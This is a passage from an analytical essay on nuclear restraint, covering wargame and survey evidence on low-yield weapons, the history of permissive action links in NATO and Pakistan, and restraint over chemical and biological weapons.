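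Most of the restraints in these wars had little to do with the size of the explosion. Suppose, in the simple decision model, that using a nuclear weapon has an expected harm of 100, with 70 from the risk of retaliation, a wider war and the anger of allies, and 30 from the destruction the weapon causes. A weapon that does one-fifth of the damage lowers the total to 76. The threshold for use has fallen, but a leader will still hold back unless the expected benefit is above 76. The benefit may fall too, since a smaller weapon destroys less of the enemy's army. The fact that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is therefore compatible with the claim that smaller weapons lower the threshold, as long as the other expected harms have kept it high.

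### The SIGNAL wargame

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, tested the claim with an online wargame called SIGNAL, which let them change the weapons and keep everything else the same. Three players each ran an invented country, Green, Purple or Orange, and competed over five rounds to build towns and bases, gather resources and avoid losing territory. All three countries had conventional forces, but only Green and Purple had nuclear weapons.

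Each round began with a signalling phase, in which players put tokens on places they might attack and laid cards face down to prepare possible actions. Opponents could see that a card was nuclear but not which weapon it was or where it would land. Players then chose which prepared actions to carry out, in random order, and collected their income. Players could also bargain. Some asked others to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and some made alliances and broke them.

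In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield nuclear weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six spaces. In another 216 games, they also had "tailored" weapons. One was an accurate low-yield weapon that destroyed a single space, and the other produced an electromagnetic pulse that disabled the infrastructure on a space. The pulse weapon accounted for just under 4 per cent of nuclear use, so the experiment mostly tests low yield and accuracy. The 1,275 players came from a university laboratory at Berkeley, an online marketplace for paid tasks, and other volunteers.

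Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people about three scenes from a similar crisis. An adversary planned a military base in a nearby country, then an unknown attacker launched a cyber attack, and finally there was a nuclear threat. Respondents could recommend as many responses to their leader as they liked. As in the game, some had only high-yield nuclear weapons and others also had tailored ones.

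To analyse both experiments, Reddie and Goldblum used logistic regression, in which the chance of nuclear use is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x))

where x is 1 if tailored weapons are available and 0 if they are not. In the survey, b₀ was −0.722 and b₁ was 1.316, so the chance rose from 33 to 64 per cent. The other percentages below follow from their coefficients in the same way.

| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well | Statistically significant? |
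|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame: any nuclear use | 73% | 73% | No |
| Wargame: any nuclear use, leaving out the last round | 61% | 66% | No |
| Wargame: high-yield use | 71% | 69% | No |
| Survey: any nuclear use recommended | 33% | 64% | Yes |
| Survey: high-yield use recommended | 33% | 20% | Yes |
| Survey: nuclear use as first choice | 9% | 15% | No |

In this study's survey, tailored weapons made nuclear use more likely while replacing high-yield use. Some summaries attribute both effects to the study as a whole, but the wargame results lean only slightly the same way, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Reddie and Goldblum acknowledge this but still write that both methods support substitution, which overstates the wargame evidence.

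In the survey, for every person who switched from a high-yield weapon to a tailored one, more than two recommended nuclear use who otherwise would not have. This assumes that everyone who would have recommended a high-yield weapon would still have recommended some nuclear weapon when tailored ones were also available. But the tailored group had more nuclear options on its list, so people who ticked many boxes were more likely to tick at least one nuclear option. The difference between the groups also shrank when Reddie and Goldblum counted only the recommendations that people ranked highly. Tailored weapons seem to have led many people to include nuclear use among their recommendations without making it the preferred response for most of them.

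The wargame's 425 games are too few to rule out an effect of small weapons in either direction. The result is compatible with small weapons lowering the share of games with nuclear use to about 64 per cent, raising it to about 81 per cent, or anything in between. A separate analysis of the 850 players with nuclear weapons gives the same estimate, apparently because it counts each game's outcome once for each nuclear player, so it adds no independent evidence.

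The two experiments may differ because players in the wargame faced an opponent who could hit back, while survey respondents faced no retaliation. That would be a reason to trust the wargame more. But players used nuclear weapons in almost three-quarters of the games even when they had only large ones, which makes the game poorly suited to detecting anything that lowers the threshold for nuclear use. Players were also losing only coloured spaces on a map, and those who waited until the last round had no reason to fear retaliation. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), who built the game, describe it in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* as a laboratory for testing hypotheses and say that it lacks the contact with professional policymakers that traditional wargames offer.

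### What surveys say about the nuclear taboo

Many scholars believe that nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945 because of a "nuclear taboo", a moral rule that makes their use almost unthinkable. A strong taboo would cover small weapons as well as large ones. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, found only a weak aversion among the American public. Participants read a story in which the United States could attack a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. People who still objected to using nuclear weapons seemed to worry mainly that other countries would follow the American example and use them against the United States or its allies.

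In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated the choice that Truman faced in 1945. According to Stanford News (2017), a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 read a scenario in which Iran attacked a US warship and war followed. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, losing about 20,000 American lives, or shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. Sagan said that 60 per cent of people supported the bombing when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 per cent when it would kill 2 million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

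This result complicates the arguments both for and against small weapons. It suggests that the taboo is weak, as critics fear, but also that reducing civilian deaths by 95 per cent hardly makes the public more willing to use a nuclear weapon. If leaders thought the same way, a smaller yield would make them only slightly more likely to use one.

Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, found that the answer depends on which options people can compare. They gave 2,957 American adults a similar story about Iran and varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. One group chose between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, while the other chose between the ground war and a strike that would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, both groups could choose the ground war or either strike.

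When people saw only one strike, 31.6 per cent of those who saw the less deadly one preferred it to the ground war, compared with 27.6 per cent of those who saw the deadlier one. The difference was larger when many soldiers were at risk. With 40,000 American lives at stake, support was 50 per cent for the strike that killed 100,000 civilians and 36 per cent for the one that killed 2 million. With 1,000 or fewer at stake, the number of civilian deaths made little difference to support. A less destructive weapon may therefore make the most difference to leaders who are already under heavy pressure.

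The larger change came when people who had first seen the deadlier strike learned of the less deadly one. Total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent. Of the 428 people who switched to the less deadly strike, 259 had first chosen the deadlier one and 169 had chosen the ground war. So about 60 per cent of them replaced one nuclear strike with another, and 40 per cent newly supported a nuclear strike. One person who had first chosen the ground war wrote that 100,000 deaths seemed "kind of like a bargain" compared with 2 million.

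The comparison could also have the opposite effect. Some who had preferred the less deadly strike switched to the deadlier one, often out of anger at Iran. Others rejected nuclear weapons after seeing the two death tolls side by side. In the group that saw the less deadly strike first, these changes offset the new support, and the total rose only from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent. Both groups were eventually offered the same three options, but their support for nuclear use differed by almost 8 percentage points because of what they had seen first.

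The study shows that a less deadly option can increase use, but it does not test smaller warheads directly, as the SIGNAL survey does. Respondents chose between two locations in the same city for a bomb of the same yield and accuracy. An option that kills 100,000 people is also far deadlier than an attack with a small warhead on an isolated base would be. People might find such an attack acceptable in itself, not merely better than a deadlier one, in which case the study would understate the effect of smaller warheads on use.

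Later work has also challenged the idea that foreign opinion would restrain a leader. NSC 68, a major American policy paper of 1950, predicted that the American public would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while many Western Europeans would doubt that it was just (Schwartz 2024). But in surveys in the United States and India, reported in Lawfare, people were as willing to support a nuclear strike by a friendly country as one by their own, with support ranging from 37 to 54 per cent. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, however, so the respondents had less reason to fear retaliation than Attlee did in 1950.

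Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the best-known surveys use invented scenarios with no real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on why states have not used nuclear weapons, accepts that experiments have produced impressive evidence that moral concerns do not strongly limit public attitudes. But it argues that this research rests on weak theory and is therefore a poor guide to past and future decisions.

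### Officials were more cautious in wargames

In *Would US Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) looked for evidence closer to real decisions by studying declassified records of 26 wargames that American officials and military officers played between 1958 and 1972. The players worked through political crises and wars with a range of enemies, and were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against countries that had none.

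Fear of nuclear retaliation by the enemy therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although an enemy without nuclear weapons might have had an ally with them. The United States had thousands of low-yield weapons at the time, but the players were still reluctant to use nuclear weapons, as Johnson was at Khe Sanh.

The games cannot show whether players would have been even more reluctant with only large weapons. Letchford and colleagues point out that organisers almost never repeated a traditional wargame with the same starting conditions, so researchers cannot compare games that differ only in the weapons available. According to Reddie and Goldblum, some games also stopped as soon as somebody used a nuclear weapon, so they cannot show whether a small nuclear attack would have escalated.

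### Would a president choose differently?

A president who orders a nuclear strike will be responsible for it for the rest of his life, and perhaps for the destruction of his own cities. He can also ask for another plan, which most survey respondents can't do. The survey by Slovic and colleagues, for example, offered no ceasefire or negotiation, so respondents who disliked both a long ground war and a nuclear attack still had to choose one. These differences are a reason to expect real leaders to use nuclear weapons less often than players and respondents do.

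These studies do not show that leaders would be less sensitive than the public to a weapon's size. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's drone study responded more strongly to the type of aircraft than the public did, perhaps because they better understood what each aircraft could do. In SIGNAL, players who had worked in national security were no less likely than other players to use nuclear weapons, and the use of high-yield weapons was significantly higher in games with more of these players. Reddie and Goldblum also cite research that found few differences between the decisions of elites and those of ordinary people.

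The effect of comparison could be even stronger in a nuclear crisis, when a president may have only minutes to choose from a short list that military advisers have prepared. Slovic and colleagues warn that advisers could influence the choice, even unintentionally, by placing a moderate strike beside an extreme one. The choice would also depend heavily on who was president. Respondents with the most punitive views on matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those with the least punitive views.

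### How large is the effect likely to be?

Less destructive nuclear weapons probably make some people readier to use them. In the surveys, the increase ranged from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points, depending on the alternatives and the order in which people saw them. The wargame results are too imprecise to narrow that range. The wars and the officials' wargames suggest that the effect on an actual decision would usually be smaller, because concerns about retaliation, escalation and military usefulness restrained leaders whatever the yield.

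Even a small increase in the chance of nuclear use could cause more deaths than substituting a less deadly weapon prevents. Suppose one person picked at random from the second group in the 2026 Iran survey decided whether to strike. Adding the less deadly option would raise the chance of nuclear use by 12.4 percentage points but cut the expected number of civilians killed by the bomb from about 550,000 to 140,000. Suppose also that any nuclear strike might start a wider nuclear war that killed 100 million people. If the chance of that were above about 3 per cent, the higher chance of a strike would add more expected deaths than the less deadly option prevented.

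## Did locks on nuclear weapons encourage their spread or use?

Guards, orders and, since the early 1960s, coded locks control who can fire a nuclear warhead. Making the warhead smaller or more accurate does not affect this.

A simple example shows the always/never dilemma, the conflict between always firing when ordered and never firing otherwise. Suppose two officers look after a weapon. Each has a 1 per cent chance of trying to fire it without orders, and a 1 per cent chance of being dead or out of reach when real orders come. If either officer can fire the weapon alone, the chance of an unauthorised shot is about 2 per cent, and the chance that nobody can carry out a real order is 0.01 per cent. If firing takes both officers, the two figures swap. (This assumes that the officers' failures are independent.)

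A permissive action link (PAL) lets a crew keep a warhead beside its aircraft or missile while someone higher up holds the code that unlocks it. This makes unauthorised use much harder without needing more people at the weapon, but it also means the crew cannot carry out a genuine order if the code does not arrive.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

During the 1950s the United States supplied its NATO allies with aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and kept warheads for them in Europe. By law, the warheads had to stay in American custody until the president released them. But some allied fighter-bombers were on quick-reaction alert, ready to take off within minutes with American bombs already attached.

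In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, toured NATO bases. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with them, later recalled armed allied aircraft guarded by a single young American soldier. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* reproduces commentary from a document collection by William Burr of the National Security Archive. It describes the committee's continuing concern that the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied fighter-bombers.

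Orders were the main safeguard. A task force under General Earle Partridge reported that commanders could not fire, or make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe. According to OpEdNews, the task force found that weapons under American control were adequately protected, but it recommended steps to stop anyone from seizing those meant for allied forces.

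Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the case for locks in a memorandum of 29 May 1962. He listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a mentally ill individual from setting off a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle.
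4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first aim at least in part. The last aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one.

He gave Kennedy five options. The narrowest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would take until June 1963. The widest covered every weapon dispersed to NATO in Europe, whether for American or allied forces, and the bombs for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. It would take until August 1964 and cost about $23 million. Kennedy chose the widest on 6 June in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963)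 gave the programme the highest national priority.

The first locks were simple. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On some older bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), a memorandum apparently by General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, reports that a combination lock developed at the Sandia laboratory would delay an intruder who knew how to dismantle a warhead by only two to four hours. The Livermore laboratory was working on a system that would also resist tampering, but it would take several years and could not be added to old weapons. Wiesner's programme had no lock for the Davy Crockett, the small battlefield weapon that soldiers might have carried closest to the enemy.

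### Did locks make it acceptable to station more weapons abroad?

The most useful evidence comes from a briefing that officials gave the Joint Committee five weeks before Kennedy's memorandum. The notes, *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), record that the United States had put about 500 warheads in Europe for allied forces by the time Kennedy took office in January 1961. His administration then largely stopped sending more while it studied how to guard and control them. By early 1962 the Defense Department thought protection had improved enough to continue. It proposed sending about 1,000 more warheads: 125 for strike aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. This would bring the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July.

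Kennedy agreed, subject to several conditions, including top priority for locks on the Jupiters and later on other weapons. So the promise of better control was part of the bargain. But when the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, asked about timing, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric told him that the warheads would be sent out before the locks were ready. The Jupiters would get locks first, and even that work might take until the autumn of 1963.

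Gilpatric gave three reasons for sending the warheads that would have applied even if PALs had not existed. The main one was that the United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear weapons, so he felt bound to supply the warheads, though he admitted that this was doing things in the wrong order. He added that the Soviet forces facing these units had nuclear weapons, and that General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, wanted his own forces to be able to cover Soviet targets.

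The locks were more useful for answering objections. Senator Henry Jackson told officials that arming allies' strike aircraft with nuclear weapons was proliferation under another name. When a committee aide asked whether the government would explain publicly how it kept custody of bombs on alert aircraft, officials preferred to avoid details, at least until locks had made that custody more effective. A government may find it easier to go ahead with a policy if it expects to have a better answer for its critics later.

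Figures for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, including those for American forces, are consistent with locks having played a modest role. *7,000 Warheads in NATO's Forces* (National Security Archive, 2015) traces the best-known figure to a September 1966 newspaper report, in which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the total at 7,000 and said it had doubled in five years.

| Date | American nuclear weapons in Europe | Coded locks |
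|---|---|---|
| 1961 | About 3,500, from McNamara's statement | None |
| 1966 | About 7,000 | Widest programme had been due to finish in August 1964 |
| 1973 | Still about 7,000, with rises and falls | In use |
| After 1991 | A few hundred | In use |
| 2025 | About 100 | On the remaining bombs |

The first 3,500 weapons arrived in Europe without coded locks. Deployment of the roughly 1,000 weapons that Kennedy approved in spring 1962 also went ahead without waiting for the locks. If all of these were new to Europe, they accounted for more than a quarter of the increase by 1966. The total then stayed roughly level while locks became normal, and it fell by more than 90% after the Cold War. The yearly totals were still secret in 2015, so it is impossible to compare the pace of deployment just before and after engineers fitted the locks.

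The US Navy offers a rough comparison. It had thousands of nuclear weapons at sea from the 1960s, according to figures obtained by the National Security Archive. Its submarine-launched missiles had no PALs during the Cold War, yet the United States deployed them in large numbers. However, a submarine is much harder to seize than an airfield in a foreign country, so locks may still have affected deployment on land.

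Worries about control limited some deployments. Kennedy withheld nuclear weapons from Turkish strike aircraft for the time being, and barred two-stage weapons, the design used for the largest explosions, from alert aircraft. A good lock could have weakened the case for such limits. Locks probably helped keep a policy of wide deployment politically acceptable, and may have extended it slightly, but the policy and most of the weapons came before the locks.

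### Did locks make leaders readier to order a nuclear strike?

Kennedy's advisers wanted options other than surrender or all-out nuclear war. NATO adopted a version of this idea, called flexible response, in 1967. The alliance would first meet an attack with conventional forces and, if those forces failed, could use a limited number of nuclear weapons.

A president who orders a limited nuclear strike needs to know that nobody will fire more weapons than ordered. Wiesner mentioned that different weapons could have different codes, which would let a president release one unit's weapons and keep the rest locked. In the simple decision model, this lowers the expected harm from a limited strike because local commanders are less likely to widen the war themselves. The locks could therefore make an authorised strike more attractive.

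Locks could plausibly have encouraged the spread or use of nuclear weapons, but there is no evidence that they affected a decision. None of Wiesner's four aims was to make a nuclear order easier to give. At Khe Sanh, President Johnson worried about a wider war with China, a danger that better locks would not have reduced. Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, find that explicit nuclear threats and raised alert levels have been rare since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. If locks had made leaders bolder, one would expect the opposite. The crisis itself and the growth of the Soviet arsenal explain that caution better than the locks do.

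Locks that made captured warheads useless could also reduce the pressure on a commander near the front to seek permission to fire before the enemy captures his weapons. Sandia's first design would have reduced that pressure very little, because it would have delayed Soviet engineers with a captured warhead by only four hours.

The locks also did not settle who would take part in the decision to use nuclear weapons. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels 2022) describes how the United States resisted giving each of NATO's fifteen members a veto, because any one of them could then have blocked nuclear use. European governments had mixed feelings. A veto might stop the Americans from acting against their interests, but if the Americans could refuse to use nuclear weapons in Europe's defence, the Soviet Union might doubt the threat. In the mid-1950s, some Danish officials worried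 that if the public learned Denmark had a say, it would press the government to refuse. NATO kept the procedure vague to avoid exposing these differences. Burr's collection on British-American agreements, published by the National Security Archive, shows that the Americans wanted loose understandings that would preserve "freedom of action".

A permissive action link (PAL) lets the United States physically prevent an ally from using a nuclear weapon, but doesn't let the ally prevent the United States from using one. Majnemer, in *A Nuclear Veto?*, examines how this works for the B61 bombs now in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. An ally cannot use one until the United States authorises its use and hands over the bomb. If the ally objects to an American order, it can keep its own pilots on the ground, or try to close its airspace and obstruct American movements. An Italian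 refusal could stop a strike from Ghedi, where Italian aircraft would carry the bombs, but at Aviano, also in Italy, American crews would carry them, so Italy would have to obstruct American forces.

In 1962, Italy and the United States signed an agreement to decide jointly on any use of American nuclear weapons stored in Italy. The lock does nothing to enforce Italy's say in that decision. A reliable lock therefore removes one difficulty for a president planning a limited strike but leaves the political difficulty, which could be larger.

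### Did locks prevent unauthorised use?

Wiesner expected the first locks to give "further and probably decisive protection against individual psychotics" and to deter troops from firing without permission in a crisis. The case for the locks rests mostly on how they work. A pilot without the code cannot arm the bomb, whatever he decides, so the lock is a much stronger barrier than an order or one guard with a rifle.

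The historical record shows little about whether the locks prevented unauthorized use, because nobody is known to have fired a nuclear weapon without authority before or after they were introduced. Britain's air-dropped bombs had no coded locks up to their retirement in 1998. The BBC reported in 2007 that crews armed them with a key like one for a bicycle lock, yet none went off without orders. But Britain relied on a small, professional group of officers under their own government, while the Joint Committee was worried about many units in several countries, some with unstable politics.

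Many American officers disliked the locks because they gave more weight to "always" than to "never". They feared that a device added in a hurry might fail, or that a code might not get through after a Soviet attack destroyed headquarters and radio links. Wiesner answered that the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He accepted that a weapon would not work without its code, but called this a problem of communication and management. A system that could send an order to fire should, in its simplest form, be able to send a number too.

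His other reassurance was that commanders could hold the codes at any level. If necessary, the president could release them to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would restore the same readiness and control as before the locks. This made the locks easier for the armed forces to accept, but it also meant their protection could disappear when war seemed close.

When headquarters releases the code matters because the risk of unauthorised use is probably highest in a crisis. Suppose 80 per cent of a year's risk falls in a few weeks of extreme tension, and a lock removes 90 per cent of the risk while higher headquarters keeps the code. The lock then cuts the year's total risk by 90 per cent if headquarters keeps the code all year, but by only 18 per cent if it releases the code to the field when the crisis begins.

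During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy worried that the crews of the Jupiter missiles in Turkey might fire if the Soviet Union attacked them, so he asked for new instructions forbidding this without his order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that standing orders already forbade it, but Kennedy insisted on sending the new instructions. His concern makes it hard to argue that the promised locks had already made him comfortable with the missiles.

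The best-known dispute about military resistance concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in silos in the United States. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists an August 1963 government paper on a permissive link for the missile. In 2004 Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. He said the command worried less about unauthorised launches than about safeguards that might delay authorised ones. Blair also said that he told McNamara decades later that the locks McNamara had ordered had given no protection, and that McNamara was outraged.

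The Air Force denied this in a written answer to Congress, reported by *Foreign Policy* in 2014, which said that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The dispute remains open, because Blair had first-hand experience of the launch procedures but published no document that settles the matter, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in rejecting the story. The story concerns a launch system in the United States, so it is not evidence that commanders in Europe set their warhead codes to zero.

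Locks very probably reduced the risk of unauthorised use wherever headquarters kept real codes away from the crews. How much they reduced it depended on when commanders planned to release those codes, which outsiders seldom know.

### Should nuclear states give their locks to others?

In December 1962 a senior Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States would benefit if Soviet officers could not fire nuclear weapons without orders. The same reasoning later led some American experts to argue for helping every country that acquires nuclear weapons to prevent their unauthorized use.

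One argument against helping countries make their nuclear weapons safer is that a government that expects this help has one less reason not to build a bomb. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, point out that refusing help is also risky, because the rules that deny countries nuclear materials and equipment make it more likely that a country that defies them will end up with an unsafe arsenal.

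Feaver and Niou use formal models to compare three American responses to a new nuclear programme: keep condemning it in the hope of reversing it, attack it, or accept it and help make it safe. The best choice depends partly on whether the United States puts preventing proliferation above everything else or is willing to compromise. It also depends on the new nuclear state's size, friendliness and tolerance for risk, and on whether it has only built a weapon or has already deployed it. For a small enemy such as North Korea, the models describe a contest of signals in which the United States wants North Korea never to deploy its weapons and North Korea wants the United States never to attack.

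Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998, was a harder case because it was an American partner, but after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that extremists might steal one of its weapons or find help inside its armed forces. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal with training, fences, detectors and other equipment. The Bush administration considered sharing its weapon locks, known as PALs, but decided against it, partly because of legal limits on assisting another country's nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their bombs.

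In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a technical reason why such help is difficult. One country can explain the general idea of a coded lock to another in a speech, as McNaughton did, but building an advanced lock into a warhead takes practical knowledge that specialists pass on by working together. That work may reveal secrets about either side's weapons. Ding argues that sharing the knowledge therefore requires trust between the two countries' scientists as well as a political decision. Pakistan, for example, lacked that trust and feared a hidden switch.

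Supporters of sharing lock technology emphasised the risk of accidents and theft, which could kill people far beyond Pakistan. Most outside experts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft in peacetime, perhaps partly disassembled. Separation is a crude safeguard, but it protects against both theft and unauthorised use. Critics feared that locks would make Pakistan more comfortable with keeping weapons ready, since a general who trusted them might decide that separation was no longer necessary.

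This would be risk compensation, and the arithmetic from the invented strikes applies here too. Suppose Pakistan kept 10 weapons ready to fire, each carrying one unit of risk, and a lock cut that to a fifth of a unit. Total risk would fall from 10 units to 2 if nothing else changed. If the lock persuaded Pakistan to keep 40 weapons ready, total risk would be 8 units, still below the original 10, but with 60 it would be 12. The critics are right only if the number of ready weapons grows more than fivefold, or if the lock works much worse than its designers expect.

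Pakistan says it later developed its own coded locks. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a short-range missile intended to carry a small nuclear warhead against an invading army. The missile would have to be near the front to be useful. Pakistani officials presented it as an answer to Indian plans for a rapid, limited invasion. Although the order of events fits the critics' fear, that threat would have given Pakistan a reason to build the missile with or without locks.

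If locks encouraged anything in Europe or Pakistan, it was most likely deployment, with more weapons placed near the front or kept ready to fire. The evidence for this is suggestive in both places but not conclusive. There is a plausible mechanism by which locks could lead a government to use nuclear weapons or come closer to ordering their use, but no known example of this happening.

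## Were weapons that could not be controlled held back?

If better control makes leaders readier to use a weapon, we would expect them to hold back weapons whose effects they cannot confine. Poison gas drifts with the wind, germs can spread from person to person, and malicious software can copy itself between networks. All three can harm the user's own side or bystanders. But governments have also avoided these weapons because they feared retaliation, had signed treaties or were unprepared, so non-use alone does not show that poor control was the reason.

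### Gas on the Western Front

The great powers had small stocks of chemical weapons in 1914 but made little use of them in the first months of the First World War. The Hague Convention of 1899 had banned poison in warfare. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013), armies also struggled to get the chemicals to the enemy without endangering their own troops.

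These obstacles did not last long. In April 1915 Germany released 168 tons of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. The wind there usually blew towards the German lines, so the Germans had to wait for it to change. The cloud opened a gap of more than four miles in the Allied line, but German soldiers refused to walk into it.

Britain condemned the attack, then used chlorine itself at Loos in northern France that September. *The Battle of Loos, 1915* gives the quantity as 140 tons in 5,100 cylinders, which was meant to overwhelm the primitive German masks. In places the wind blew the gas back into the British trenches, causing 2,632 British gas casualties. The History Learning Site puts the deaths at seven and says the order to release the gas stood despite reports from the front that the air was too calm. One officer near the La Bassée Canal thought the conditions were wrong and opened his cylinders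 only when ordered to.

The British commanders knew that gas could drift and used it anyway. Britain suffered about 59,000 casualties in two weeks at Loos, and the gas casualties were equivalent to roughly 4 per cent of these. Generals who would accept such heavy losses for a chance to break through had little reason to hold back gas because of the wind. The officer at the canal had more reason to hesitate, since his own men were beside the cylinders.

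In April 1916 a German gas cloud blew back on Bavarian troops at Hulluch, near Loos, but the use of gas continued to grow. By the armistice the great powers had made almost 200,000 tons. Armies increasingly fired gas in artillery shells, which gave the attacker more control by releasing it over the enemy's trenches. They also gave their soldiers better masks, which reduced the harm when gas strayed onto their own side, though they did nothing to confine it. Both changes made gas more attractive to use, but its use also grew because armies wanted to answer the enemy's gas with their own and because factories had needed time to produce it.

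Neither side dropped gas on cities. The Foreign Policy Research Institute suggests that this was probably because the chemicals would have dispersed too much and airmen could not aim well. Governments probably also feared reprisals and the consequences of being the first to gas civilians.

### Restraint in the Second World War

Britain and Germany entered the Second World War as parties to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, a treaty against the first use of gas, and exchanged promises to respect it. Both still expected gas warfare and prepared for it, but neither used gas on the battlefield against the other.

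Fear of retaliation explains this restraint better than the difficulty of controlling gas in the wind does. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, points out that Italy used gas against Ethiopians in 1936 and Japan used it against the Chinese. Gas was no easier to confine in Ethiopia than in France, but Ethiopia could not retaliate with gas. In Europe, bombers could have carried gas to the attacker's own cities. In 1942 Churchill publicly threatened Germany with gas attacks if it used gas against the Soviet Union.

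American plans also changed with the danger of retaliation. Enemy bombers could not reach the United States, and its 1938 plan for a war with Japan authorised toxic agents from the start, according to *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV*, a blog post by Trefz that cites a 1996 history. By 1945 Generals George Marshall and Douglas MacArthur wanted to use gas in the Pacific. In *Poison Gas*, a reply to a reader, the historian Barton Bernstein writes that they did not seem worried about delivery problems, perhaps because they planned to drop the gas from the air well before American troops advanced. Under that plan, the drifting gas would have harmed mostly Japanese soldiers and civilians.

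The United States did not lack gas either. It had built up 146,000 tons, twice Germany's stock and twenty times Japan's, according to American Heritage (1985). Lack of preparation mattered more in Germany. Legro (2000) reports that many of Germany's newest chemical agents were not ready to deliver when war began, and that a shortage of raw materials and early victories with conventional weapons then made gas a lower priority.

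Fear of retaliation explains only part of British policy. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), Legro argues that British officers disliked gas because it complicated the battlefield and brought in civilian chemists. In 1942 the Army preferred to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, since a British response might have led to gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the military chiefs still refused to accept the evidence. That year they also resisted replacing explosive and incendiary bombs with gas, arguing that the existing bombs were known to work, so their concern was more about the reliability of gas than about its drift.

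Poor control probably mattered less. Mustard gas stays on the ground for days, and *Poison Gas in War*, a wartime article in The New Republic, argued that it would have slowed Germany's own advance. Bernstein concedes that such problems may have influenced Churchill's advisers, who opposed gas and eventually rejected anthrax too.

Bombing is a useful comparison because it was also very inaccurate and governments had also tried to limit it. On 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot factories and refineries about 20 miles east of London and hit the capital. Churchill called for retaliation the next day and sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. Poor control therefore helped to start the escalation, although Legro thinks Churchill may have known that the German raid was an accident, and attributes the British response largely to the Royal Air Force's belief in bombing. Inaccuracy did not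 hold either air force back in the following years, since stray bombs fell mainly on the enemy's people.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council summarised a review of American chemical and biological weapons for President Richard Nixon's advisers. The staff described biological agents as "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even to a large target area, and "relatively unreliable", because the effects were difficult to predict.

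The staff gave other reasons to doubt that lethal biological weapons had any military use. The weapons would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. Retaliating with them would be slow because the United States would have to detect the attack, deliver its own weapons and wait for people to fall ill. Keeping a full biological arsenal would do "unacceptable" political damage. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported limiting the programme to defensive research.

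On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. The main reason he gave in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) was that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He warned of global epidemics and harm to future generations. He did not mention that nuclear weapons made biological ones redundant, an argument that would have been awkward in a speech about peace.

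After the same review, Nixon promised not to use chemical weapons first but did not give them up, and the United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents. This fits the idea that governments are more willing to give up weapons they cannot control. But American officials also had a reason to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent, because they believed the Soviet Union had stronger chemical forces in Europe. They knew much less about Soviet biological weapons and doubted that answering a biological attack in kind would achieve anything.

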